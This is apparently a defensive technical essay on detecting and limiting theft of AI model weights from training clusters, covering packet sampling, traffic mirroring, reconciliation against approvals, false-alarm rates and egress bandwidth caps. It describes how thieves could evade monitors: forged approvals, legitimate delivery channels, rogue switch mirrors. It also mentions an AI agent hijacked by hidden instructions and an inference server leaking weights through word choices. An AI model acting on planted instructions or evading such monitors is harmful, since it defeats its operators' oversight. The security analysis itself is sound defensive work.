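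So a defender is very unlikely to miss a transfer of this size for lack of samples. But the example cluster's gradient traffic would produce about 2.7 billion samples per hour, even if each packet had only one chance of selection, and storing them raw would take about 8.4 TB a day. It is better to add them up for each pair of endpoints and keep only the totals. If switches at every hop take samples, the collector should count only those from ports that face machines, or it will count some transfers several times.

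Sorting samples by sender and receiver makes the theft much easier to find. Suppose a thief gathers the weights on one training accelerator over an hour. Its port would yield about 167,000 samples of normal gradient traffic, all from the few neighbours that send to it in the ring. The theft would add 15,000, mostly from accelerators that don't otherwise send to it. Sampling misses some packets, but every sample comes from a real one, so even a few samples between two unrelated jobs prove that someone sent data between them, provided the addresses are genuine.

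Samples can prove that a transfer took place but not that it was theft, because a restart or a weight refresh could produce just as many samples with new endpoints. More frequent sampling would measure the transfer more precisely but wouldn't reveal the reason for it.

### Where a full copy is practical

A switch with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s carries up to 51.2 Tb/s. Mirroring all of that traffic would produce 6.4 TB of data per second, more than three times the size of the example model's weights, and would need another 64 ports of the same speed. Mirroring all of the example cluster's gradient traffic would keep about 1,020 such ports continuously busy, even at the average rate of 102 TB per second.

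Copying only headers reduces the volume but still leaves many packets to process. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) gives the overhead of each RoCE packet as 66 bytes. If the switch kept the first 128 bytes of every packet, the copied traffic would fall to about 1.6 Tb/s, which fits on two ports, but the collector would still have to handle 1.5 billion packets per second. If the switch could filter by operation code and copy only the first packet of each 512 KB message, the load would drop to 12 million packets per second, or about 12 Gb/s. A defender would then have the declared length of every RDMA request through that switch, which sampling cannot provide.

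Gateways are the best place to copy traffic in full, because every network theft has to cross the boundary somewhere and one spare 100 Gb/s port can carry all the outbound traffic of a 100 Gb/s gateway. The payload will often be unreadable, but the mirror records every connection, including ones too small for sampling to catch. Even with 5.8 TB of deltas a day, the example developer could store several days of complete traffic.

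A defender can leave out much of the storage network's traffic by mirroring only data that leaves storage, because a thief has to read the weights, whereas saving a checkpoint writes them. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a cluster whose servers read at an average of 151 GB/s during restarts, and two 800 Gb/s ports could carry a full copy of that traffic. A system like Meta's, with peaks of 7 TB/s, would need 70 such ports. The requests that machines send to storage are much smaller than the data that comes back and often identify the requested file, so an operator of a large system could mirror the requests in full and only sample the data.

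The back-end fabric is the worst place to copy traffic in full, and MRC makes copying even harder. If a connection spreads its packets evenly over 256 paths, a tap on a link in one path would capture only about 8 GB of a 2 TB theft. To capture all of it, the defender would have to mirror the switch ports that face the machine. In the largest clusters, each network card connects to four or eight parallel networks, so the defender would need a mirror on every one.

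Mirroring only selected traffic is more realistic on the fabric. The switches could copy any packet whose sender and receiver belong to different jobs, along with everything sent to login and data-preparation servers. Ordinary collectives would match neither rule, so the switches would copy little traffic. The rules would have to change whenever the scheduler started a job, and switches can hold only a limited number of them, so this works best if each job uses a contiguous block of addresses.

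### What operators have measured

The closest published example of such monitoring at scale is LLMPrism, a system by Jiang and colleagues that has run on a Huawei Cloud platform since October 2024. It uses ERSPAN to copy the relevant parts of packets to a separate server. The resulting records include each flow's source, destination, size, start time and duration, and the switches it crossed. The researchers report that LLMPrism had almost no effect on training, whereas a profiling tool on the training machines slowed some jobs by 5%.

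Lost packets, retransmissions and incomplete collection introduced errors into their flow records. A first analysis classified 96% of communicating pairs correctly from one minute of traffic, and 99.61% from ten minutes. The method reached 100% only after a further step that used the known structure of data-parallel groups to correct the mistakes. That is encouraging for a defender who wants to map normal relationships, but a theft has no such structure to help correct errors.

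Araujo and colleagues monitor much larger clusters, where training jobs run on up to 75,000 accelerators. Software agents on the machines together probe every link once per millisecond by sending packets to a switch and back. The probes locate broken links quickly and with little overhead, but they don't reveal who else is using the network. A security monitor also has to recognise the probes as harmless.

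Software on the host can record traffic in finer detail. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a library that runs the collectives and monitors each RDMA card at microsecond intervals. The library reports an anomaly only when bandwidth falls by more than half and the backlog of unsent data exceeds twice its previous maximum. A theft that left enough bandwidth for training would meet neither condition. More importantly, the library would have no record of a program that sent the weights without using it, though samples from the switches would still include that program's packets.

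### The copies as a target for theft

A serious objection to mirroring is that it creates another place to steal the weights from. A full copy of the storage traffic contains complete checkpoints, and the people who run the monitoring system may have no other reason to hold them. If the collector is outside the weight boundary, mirroring creates a permanent route for the weights to leave. A collector that receives payloads therefore has to be inside the boundary, under the same access rules as the storage servers.

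On the fabric and the storage network, most defenders can have the collector extract the addresses, sizes and times, aggregate them in memory and discard the packets. Full payloads are worth keeping mainly at the gateway, for the few days when an investigator might need them.

Samples also contain some payload. In ordinary RoCE, the headers take up about 54 bytes of a 128-byte sample, and the remaining 74 can be weights. Sharded training repeatedly sends the same parts of the model, so a collector that kept every sample would slowly accumulate fragments. But a sample always comes from the start of a packet, so if the software divides the weights at the same points each time, samples can reveal at most 74 of every 4,096 bytes, or 1.8% of the model. With 512-byte samples, the limit is 11%. Neither is enough for a working model, but there is no reason to store the payload, and the collector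 should delete it on arrival.

Packet copies are still sensitive after the payload is cut off, because RDMA headers can include the remote key that authorises access to a region of memory. The collector should delete or scramble that key too. Lin and Zhang also recommend encrypting flow records exported between security domains, since queue-pair numbers reveal details of the network's layout.

End-to-end encryption such as PSP makes stolen copies useless to anyone without the keys but leaves enough of the headers readable for most of the tests above. It is probably the best protection where the hardware supports it, although a compromised training machine could still read the unencrypted weights.

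The mirroring function also needs protection. An intruder who can change a switch's settings could mirror traffic to their own machine and copy the weights without logging in to any server that holds them. The byte totals for the sender and the intended receiver would not change. A developer should therefore require the same approval for a new mirror as for a copy of the weights, and regularly check the switch's settings from a separate system. The switch's port counters provide a second check, because a switch that mirrors 2 TB of traffic sends out 2 TB more than it receives.

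## Telling theft from work: destination, authorisation and the cost of false alarms

Packet samples record restarts, evaluations and deliveries as well as thefts. To identify a theft, a defender needs a feature found in thefts but not in normal work, and most features that are easy to measure don't meet that requirement.

### Seven features and four transfers

The table compares a theft with three routine transfers in the example cluster.

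| Feature | Gradient exchange | Checkpoint write | Delivery to an inference site | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1,020 TB per step | 14 TB | 2 TB | 2 TB, or less for a smaller version |
| Rate | Bursts at up to full port speed | 2,048 servers at once, for seconds or minutes | As fast as the link allows | Anything up to the speed of the link |
| Direction | Balanced | One way, into storage | One way, out across the boundary | One way, out across the boundary |
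| Destination | The same partners in every step | The job's usual storage servers | An approved site or bucket | A machine or account that the thief can reach |
| Timing | Every step | Every two hours or so | After a release or a training step | Whenever the thief likes |
| Protocol | RDMA | RDMA or a storage protocol | Usually encrypted web traffic | Often the same as a delivery |
| Authorisation | Scheduled job | Scheduled job and checkpoint log | Approved delivery | None, or a false one |

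Traffic volume can't distinguish theft from normal work. Inside the cluster's network, an alarm with a threshold high enough to ignore gradient exchanges and checkpoints would also miss a theft. At the network's boundary, a legitimate delivery of the full weights is the same size as a stolen copy.

The thief controls the rate and timing of the transfer, and can start during a delivery if they know the cluster's schedule. Protocol is slightly more useful because encrypted web traffic coming straight from a training accelerator would be odd, but a thief who uses a delivery server and its normal upload tool would produce nothing unusual. The direction of traffic distinguishes theft from gradient exchange and checkpoint writes, but not from a delivery.

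Destination distinguishes theft from work better, because the three routine transfers go to machines that the defender can list, whereas a thief eventually has to send the weights somewhere else. A "new" destination has to mean one that no current job, reservation or approval includes. If it meant any machine that the sender had never contacted, replacement servers and freshly reserved evaluation machines would cause false alarms several times a day. The main weakness is that a thief can use the same addresses as legitimate traffic. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* (2023) warns that thieves can send data through a cloud provider that the victim already uses, or through a trusted partner's network.

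Authorisation is the only property that by definition distinguishes the theft from all three routine transfers. Packet headers do not contain it, so the defender has to look it up in other records.

### Reconciliation, step by step

Reconciliation means matching every observed transfer with an authorised event and investigating the rest. It could work as follows.

1. Collect the transfers. Software combines flow samples, port counters and the gateway's mirror into one list, with a sender, receiver, start, end and byte count for each transfer. It can leave out anything below, say, 10 GB, as long as it keeps running totals for each destination.
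2. Join the list to the scheduler's records. The software replaces each address with the job that held that machine at the time. A transfer between two machines in the same job counts as explained if its size fits the job's settings.
3. Join storage traffic to the checkpoint manifests, which list the files in each checkpoint and their sizes. A write should correspond to a new manifest. A read should correspond to a restart, conversion or evaluation that was due to load that checkpoint.
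4. Join transfers across the boundary to approved deliveries. An approval should specify the version, source, destination, period and number of copies, and each matching transfer should use up one copy.
5. Investigate whatever remains.

Suppose that at 14:02 a delivery server starts sending data to a cloud provider over a 100 Gb/s gateway, and stops less than three minutes later after sending 2.09 TB. The release log shows that one copy of the newest model was approved to go from that server to a specific bucket between 14:00 and 15:00. The weights take up 2.00 TB, and packet headers account for the other 4% or so. The bucket's access log records one upload of 2.00 TB that finished at 14:05. Because the traffic record, the release log and the access log agree, the software closes the case without involving anyone.

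At 14:41 the same server sends another 2.09 TB to the same provider. In the network's records this transfer is identical to the first one, and it falls within the approved hour, but the first transfer has already used up the approval. The bucket's log shows that the first upload finished and no second one arrived, so this was not a retry after a failed upload. The data must have gone to another account with the same provider. An analyst would now find out which user and program started the transfer, and suspend that user's access in the meantime.

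The receiver's log resolves this case, so it is worth collecting even for deliveries that look routine. The software should also check that each authorised event has a matching transfer. If the checkpoint log contains a 14 TB save but the monitor recorded no matching traffic, a sensor has probably failed or the data took an unmonitored path.

The list of transfers has to come mainly from the network, because RDMA transfers that accelerators start themselves are invisible to the host, according to *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026). The paper's tool does record these transfers, by intercepting memory operations on the machine, and it revealed a 2.13-fold imbalance in traffic between machines that existing profilers had missed. Its records could be compared with the network's list, but they would be a poor replacement for it, because an intruder who controls the machine could switch the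 tool off.

If 99.9% of 10,000 large transfers a day match automatically, ten are left unmatched. In practice, many of these will be due to late paperwork, clocks that disagree or jobs that nobody registered, so the false-alarm rate of reconciliation depends mostly on how well the developer keeps its records, and only slightly on the statistics.

### When the thief has a valid job

The main objection to these checks is that a competent attacker will make the theft look authorised. Someone who controls a legitimate job can move data under its name, and someone who can write to the approval log can add an entry for the theft. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call one version of this the hijacked authorised agent, where an AI agent on a scientific cluster follows an attacker's hidden instructions while holding a real user's credentials. The agent passes the checks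 because its identity and permissions are genuine.

The AEGIS system deals with this by limiting each job as well as each user. Each job on the Slurm scheduler gets a signed list of the files it may read, the addresses it may contact and the amount of data it may send. Under a similar scheme, a training job in the example cluster might be allowed to write 14 TB to storage every two hours and send nothing across the boundary. A hijacked job could still gather weights among its own machines, but would have no approved way to send them out.

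AEGIS keeps its log as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. This doesn't prevent someone from adding an entry that is false from the start. To guard against such forgeries, the records have to come from systems with different administrators. If one team runs the scheduler, another runs storage and a third runs the network monitor, a thief has to get consistent entries into all of their logs and, for a delivery, into the receiver's log too.

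Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) take this furthest in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They designed a device for international agreements on AI, where the operator of the data centre is the party under suspicion. A developer worried about its own administrators has a similar problem. Taps on every wire to the outside world would compute fingerprints of all traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any fingerprint. Nobody has built the device yet, and the researchers say it still needs testing on hardware.

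Their auditor would check records at random. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 random checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records. Random checks are much weaker against a single theft. The example network carries 3.65 million large transfers a year, so 3,200 checks would have only about a 0.09% chance of including one particular transfer. A developer should therefore check every transfer that crosses the boundary and use random checks only for the traffic inside it.

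Measurements need the same protection as logs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) sets out three conditions for trusting an accelerator's own counters: the monitor must read them from a source an attacker can't alter, the hardware must sign them so nobody can substitute or replay old values, and the monitoring software must prove that it is the genuine version.

Two-person approval makes a false entry harder to create. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the group with the highest clearance. It suggests enforcing this with split cryptographic keys or a multi-party approval system. Split keys are stronger because a forged log entry can't decrypt the stored weights. The security catalogue the draft builds on also recommends rotating the pairs, which makes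 collusion harder.

Two people who had to confirm each of ByteDance's roughly 190 checkpoint loads a day would soon stop reading the requests. It seems more sensible for them to approve the rules for evaluations inside the boundary, and to approve individually each full copy that leaves it. For frequent deltas, they could approve the channel and a daily total, which would limit a thief to the difference between that total and normal use.

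None of this stops two colluding insiders, or an intruder who has taken over the machine where both approvers work. Split keys also protect only stored copies, since the weights in an accelerator's memory are usually unencrypted. If a thief takes them from there, defenders have to catch the transfer at the boundary, where it will not match any approval.

### Ten false alarms a day

Suppose that software tests the 10,000 large transfers a day and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the legitimate ones. That is ten false alarms a day. If someone steals the weights once in ten years, the security team will deal with 36,500 false alarms for every real one. The chance that a given alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

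$$P(\text{theft}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f(1-p)}$$

Here *d* is the share of thefts that raise an alarm, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of transfers that are thefts, one in 36.5 million. Even if the software never misses a theft (*d* = 1), only 0.0027% of its alarms are for actual thefts.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made the original argument. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms would be real. If the software caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With 100 false alarms a day, only 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson found no experiments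 on how security staff cope with frequent false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before it is wrong half the time.

His installation had two intrusions a day, whereas the example developer has one theft a decade. For half of the developer's alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 36.5 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30 years of traffic without a false alarm.

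The number of false alarms also depends on how many tests the software runs. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial plants, points out that a detector which decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. At the same rate, testing each of the example cluster's 16,384 accelerator ports every 30 seconds would produce about 47,000 false alarms a day.

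| What the software tests | Tests per day | False alarms at 0.1% | False alarms per theft, at one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30-second reading of every accelerator port | 47 million | 47,000 a day | 172 million |
| Every large transfer | 10,000 | 10 a day | 36,500 |
| Every boundary crossing, with a delta every ten minutes | 144 | 1 a week | 526 |

Running the same test at the boundary instead of at the ports reduces false alarms by a factor of more than 300,000, and any theft over the network must cross the boundary. This seems to me much more promising than better statistics.

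Later work has mostly accepted Axelsson's arithmetic and looked for ways to detect intrusions despite it. One way is to weigh the loss from a false alarm against the loss from a missed intrusion. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which a false alarm loses one minute, a missed intrusion loses ten, and 1% of events are incidents. Its formula triggers an alert only when the estimated probability of an incident exceeds 91%. That seems to count the base rate twice, because the estimated probability should already include it. The standard rule divides the loss from a false alarm by the sum of the two losses, which gives a threshold of about 9%.

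If an analyst needs half an hour per alarm at $100 an hour, a false alarm costs $50. Suppose a theft of model weights costs $200 million, roughly the training cost that RAND cited for Gemini Ultra. Under the standard rule, an alarm is then worth checking if there is at least a one in four million chance that it is real, provided that checking it would prevent the loss. The ten daily alarms are each about 100 times as likely to be real as that threshold requires. Checking them all would take one person about five hours a day and cost some $1.8 million over the decade. The developer can afford that, but it can't count on an analyst to keep taking alarms seriously after 20,000 of them.

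Measurements from working security teams suggest this worry is realistic. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues' study of a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to real attacks, while 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still counts the base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue.

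Reconciliation should shrink that 49%, because it gives analysts the legitimate reason before they have to ask. The usual alternative is an exclusion, a permanent exception that stops a rule from raising alerts on known activity. As *The Exclusion Ratchet* argues, exclusions accumulate and persist. An exclusion for "uploads from the delivery server" would have hidden the second transfer in the worked case, but a single-use approval would not have.

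It also helps to have few rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) studied an operations centre with about 290,000 rules, of which roughly 9,000 only provided background information. Only 791 of the others triggered during the study, and a minority of those caused most of the unnecessary work. Some rules that rarely triggered still helped to find real incidents.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting for more evidence makes sense when a transfer takes days, but it is a bad idea on a link that can carry the whole model in 40 seconds.

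### What researchers have tested

There appears to be no public test of theft detection on AI training-cluster traffic. The results below come from related problems, so they are weak evidence of how often a monitor would catch someone copying weights across a busy cluster network.

AEGIS comes closest in setting. Li, Niu and colleagues ran it on one 256-core machine of the kind that scientific clusters use, and staged four types of attack three times each. AEGIS caught all 12 attacks, typically within half a second, and raised no alerts on 42 separate legitimate actions. A conventional data-loss monitor and a file-access audit each caught two of the four types, and a method that looked for unusual behaviour in one agent at a time caught none. This supports checking authorisation over looking for unusual behaviour, although the researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks.

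The test is weaker evidence about bulk theft, because the attacks sent out only 50 to 519 bytes before detection and AEGIS intercepts calls to the operating system, which RDMA transfers bypass. Forty-two actions is also a small sample. None of them caused a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%, or 700 false alarms a day in the example network.

The most closely related test uses a model's answers. A compromised inference server could leak weights by encoding them in slightly different word choices, and a defender can check for this by replaying the same prompts on a trusted machine. Honest servers also produce small mismatches because of rounding, so the defender must again separate theft from normal variation. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a monitor that keeps a running score, starting at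 1. Once suspicious mismatches become more frequent than calibration on honest traffic predicts, each further suspicious mismatch raises the score and each clean response lowers it. The alarm goes off at 200. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs, a far better guarantee than a false-alarm rate per test.

On four open models, the monitor caught every simulated leak by an attacker who didn't know the server's random seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and never raised a false alarm. Against an attacker who knew the seed, it caught anything from none to all of the leaks within 250 responses, depending on the model and the rate of the leak. The researchers compared it with the token classifier from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set to raise an alarm at the first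 "dangerous" token. That rule flagged every honest stream and none of the leaks by the first attacker. (Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine tokens over time, so the comparison is somewhat harsh.)

A similar running score for network transfers would be attractive, but the guarantee holds only while normal traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration. The mix of jobs on a training cluster changes every few weeks, so operators would have to recalibrate often.

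Most of the data comes from detectors for ordinary networks. The software in *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) recognised traffic of the I2P anonymity network with 99.70% recall (the share of true cases found) and a false-positive rate of 0.006%. Telling theft from web browsing within that traffic was much harder. The software found 2,339 of 2,519 simulated thefts, or 92.85%, but wrongly flagged 12.57% of the browsing sessions. Detecting weight theft involves two similar tasks, recognising a weight-sized transfer and then deciding whether it is a theft.

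*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) looked for small leaks hidden in DNS lookups, which translate website names into addresses. After two days of use, the detector flagged at most one new harmless domain a day. Many of the early false alarms were legitimate services that exchanged data through DNS lookups, and the paper suggests listing such services before switching on automatic blocking. The result is encouraging for a weight boundary, where the set of legitimate destinations should be small and stable.

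Research on cluster telemetry has concentrated on detecting secret model training rather than weight theft. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using accelerator counters read once per second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a power meter that doesn't depend on the operator. On simulated data, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current that an accelerator draws. Its check caught at least 188 of 192 training episodes hidden in a day of other work, with no false alarms during text generation and at most four while the accelerator was idle.

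These methods could expose a fake training job that only copies files, because it wouldn't have the power pattern of training, but they wouldn't help detect a thief who copies weights out of a real training job.

A shared data set would let researchers test detectors properly. Los Alamos National Laboratory released flow records, without payloads, from its network as the *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017) so that researchers could study real traffic. The operator of a training cluster could release similar records, with the addresses disguised and a few staged thefts added.

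### Cutting off or asking first

On a fast gateway, only an automatic response can stop a theft in time. But it also acts on every false alarm, so whether to use one depends on what it shuts down.

Halting the training job is the most expensive option. If the example job saves a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, a sudden stop loses 1.1 hours of work on average, and reloading might take another 33 minutes, as it did on the cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*. Across 16,384 accelerators, that is about 27,000 accelerator-hours, or $54,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Saving a checkpoint before stopping would cut this loss by two thirds but give the thief a little more time. Ten false alarms a day that each halted the job would waste more than half of the training time. Cankaya and colleagues cite 419 interruptions in 54 days for Meta's Llama 3 run, which used the same number of accelerators.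 That is about eight a day from all causes, so ten false alarms a day would more than double the number of interruptions.

Blocking a single transfer is far less disruptive. If the gateway holds an unmatched delivery until an analyst approves it, a false alarm at worst leaves an inference site running an older model for a while, or some rollout machines idle. At one false alarm a week, that disruption is minor enough that a fully automatic block at the boundary seems clearly justified.

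Alarms from inside the fabric call for both an automatic response and human review. If an accelerator's server has taken in 2 TB that no record explains, the monitor can automatically close that server's routes out of the cluster and leave its training job running. A training server should send almost nothing out of the cluster anyway, so a false alarm disrupts almost nothing, and an analyst can take an hour to investigate instead of a minute.

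AEGIS escalates its responses in a similar way. It slows a job down for a minor violation, then removes its access to shared files, suspends it, and finally terminates it and revokes its credentials. AEGIS slows a job by limiting its processor time and memory, but an RDMA transfer already under way needs very little of either. To slow weight theft, the monitor should limit the network port instead.

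The draft by Thiergart and colleagues provides a model for human review, although it deals with incoming data. Software quarantines anything suspicious or ambiguous, and people decide whether to release it. If there is too much to review, the draft allows them to check only a sample. For outgoing weights, they would have to check every case, because any they skipped could be the theft.

Attackers can also abuse automatic responses. If the system halted the training job after every unmatched transfer, an intruder who could produce such transfers could stop training at will. Axelsson mentions an older trick from physical security, breaking in during busy hours, when the guards are used to the alarm going off.

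Staged thefts are a good way to counter alarm fatigue among analysts. The draft standard already requires exfiltration tests but lets the developer decide how often to run them. If a test team sent a dummy file the size of the weights across the boundary once a week, without warning the analysts, about half of the boundary alarms would come from a real transfer. The tests would also provide a detection rate, which the published research lacks.

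## Limits on outbound bandwidth: the argument and its premises

Automatic blocking stops a theft only if the monitor recognises it. An egress cap (an enforced upper limit on the data that can leave across the weight boundary) slows every transfer, including one that nobody has noticed. The cap works for weights because they are so large. A thief can send a folder of emails or source code out through almost any connection, but 2 TB of weights needs a fast link or a lot of time.

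The argument for a cap has four premises:

1. The outputs that people need from inside the boundary are far smaller than the weights.
2. The cap covers every route out.
3. An attacker can't raise the cap.
4. The delay lasts until the defender responds, or until the model is no longer worth stealing.

If all four premises are true, even an intruder who controls most of the machines inside the boundary can't get a useful copy of the weights out in time.

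### How long a cap delays a theft

If the weights take up *S* bytes and the cap is *R* bits per second, a complete copy needs at least

$$T = \frac{8S}{R}$$

seconds to leave. The table applies this to the example model. It also gives times for 200 GB, because RAND advises developers to assume that the "effective" size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their actual size. A thief might take only a 4-bit version, or only part of a mixture-of-experts model.

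| Cap | Data allowed per day | 2 TB, the full weights | 200 GB, with RAND's margin | A legitimate 40 GB delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 10.8 TB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.1 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 108 GB | 18.5 days | 44 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 18.5 days | 3.7 days |
| 25 kb/s (5% of the weights a year) | 274 MB | 20 years | 2 years | 146 days |
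| 5 kb/s (1% of the weights a year) | 55 MB | 100 years | 10 years | 2 years |

A 1 Gb/s cap gives a security team that is already on duty a few hours to act. At around 1 Mb/s, the cap begins to protect against a theft that goes unnoticed for months, but that limit also makes ordinary deliveries of model updates impractical.

### Proposed limits and deployed ones

RAND's 2024 benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 don't limit output. At SL3, everyone who works with the weights must use an interface that makes copying harder, and RAND describes three kinds. One offers only a few functions that the security team has vetted, such as sending text in and getting text back. Another lets users run any code but restricts total output, for example to "less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year". The third is an isolated network in a guarded room. A bandwidth limit is therefore optional at SL3, and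 it covers only the people who use that interface.

RAND gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 KB per hour, which would need about 570 years to send 2 TB. For researchers who need more freedom, RAND suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB each, with a hard limit on the number of these accounts, perhaps 50. For the example model, those quotas would break the 1% rule, because 50 accounts could send out 600 GB a year, or 30% of the weights. An intruder with one account would need 167 years to remove 2 TB, but one who controlled all 50 would need only 40 months, or four months to remove 200 GB. The accounts therefore need a combined limit as well as individual quotas.

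At SL4, the limit becomes compulsory and is enforced in hardware, for instance with cables of limited bandwidth. It covers all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world. RAND's example is a combined total of 5% of the weights' size per year, though it says that choosing the threshold needs more research. This limit is stricter than it looks next to the 1% at SL3, because the 5% has to include every answer sent to a customer. At SL5, weights outside production use sit on a completely isolated network.

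The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some considered them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, made the most detailed case for applying a limit to servers that answer the public. He proposed capping the total data uploaded from an inference data centre, ideally so that the total stays below the size of the weights for as long as the model is in use. He gave a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force attackers to breach the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that a serious effort to restrict uploads would be useful even without a strong guarantee. These are informed guesses, because he isn't a security expert and no expert had reviewed the post.

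Anthropic had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold weights, and security systems can block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic called the measure experimental and expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". It did not say how fast data could leave or how much could leave in total, so an outsider can't place the deployed control in the table above.

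Anthropic reported one immediate benefit in detection and response, which improved because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems to introduce the limits. Anthropic's full report also described the controls as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the firmest requirement. It builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. One of these, SC-7(10), requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and test their defences. The draft's guidance for SC-7(10) adds a limit on data leaving each Weight Enclave, enforced by hardware so that it holds even when detection fails. Transfers too large for the limit must go on encrypted physical media. Organisations must also track their bandwidth use and look for hidden data in permitted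 traffic.

The draft gives no figure for the bandwidth limit and lists the thresholds among its open questions. Developers are to set the limit based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect. The requirement applies only when the outputs that must cross the boundary are much smaller than the model. Otherwise, the developer needs a different control.

RAND returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which proposes buildings designed from the start to run trained models under attack from the most advanced states. The buildings would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and divide the system into strictly separated parts. RAND considers the technology proven but recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. Later that month, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned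 the middle level into a framework of 262 controls against organised crime and insiders. A developer could phase in these controls within six to 12 months, so any output limit has to fit into data centres that already exist.

| Source | Status | What the limit covers | Size of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 in 2024 | Proposed, as one of three options | Researchers who run their own code on the weights | 1% of the weights a year, as an example |
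| RAND, SL4 in 2024 | Proposed | Every continuous connection | 5% of the weights a year, as an example |
| Greenblatt | Proposed | All uploads from an inference data centre | Ideally less than the weights in total |
| Anthropic | Deployed in 2025, in preliminary form | Data leaving the secure environments that hold weights | Not published |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Proposed, in a draft | All network output from a Weight Enclave | Left open |

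### Whether the needed outputs are small enough

A training cluster has to send out little more than progress figures and test results. A popular public inference service has to send out far more, because its product is text. Greenblatt cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, including the space, that is 600 GB a day, almost a third the size of the example model's weights.

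That figure is now old and probably much too low, but it covered all of OpenAI's models. Greenblatt assumed that the strongest one, which most needs protection, produced a tenth of the words. He also proposed compressing them, with the help of a weaker model that the developer could afford to lose:

1. An outer data centre receives the user's question and passes it to an inner data centre, the only place that holds the strong model's weights.
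2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre encodes the answer as a series of corrections to what the weaker model would have predicted, and sends out only those.
4. The outer data centre has its own copy of the weaker model. It uses the corrections to rebuild the answer and sends it to the user.

The method, called arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂ *p* bits to encode a token to which the weaker model gave probability *p*. A token predicted with 99% confidence takes about 0.015 bits, while one given a 1% chance takes about 6.6 bits. The scheme therefore saves the most bandwidth when the two models usually agree. The question does not need to be sent back out, because the outer data centre already has it.

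The table gives the daily output and the time a thief would need to send out 2 TB if the cap equaled that output.

| Output | Data per day | Time for 2 TB at that cap |
|---|---|---|
| All models, 100 billion words | 600 GB | 3.3 days |
| Strongest model, 10 billion words | 60 GB | 33 days |
| The same 10 billion words at 1 bit per token | 1.7 GB | 3.3 years |
| The same 10 billion words at 0.1 bits per token | 0.17 GB | 33 years |

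These times assume that the thief takes over the whole connection, which would interrupt the service. They also leave out the spare capacity that a real service needs for busy hours. RAND's example of 5% a year would allow 0.27 GB a day, so this service would fit within the limit only at 0.1 bits per token. In the small experiment that accompanied Greenblatt's post, compression got below 1 bit per token, but he thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

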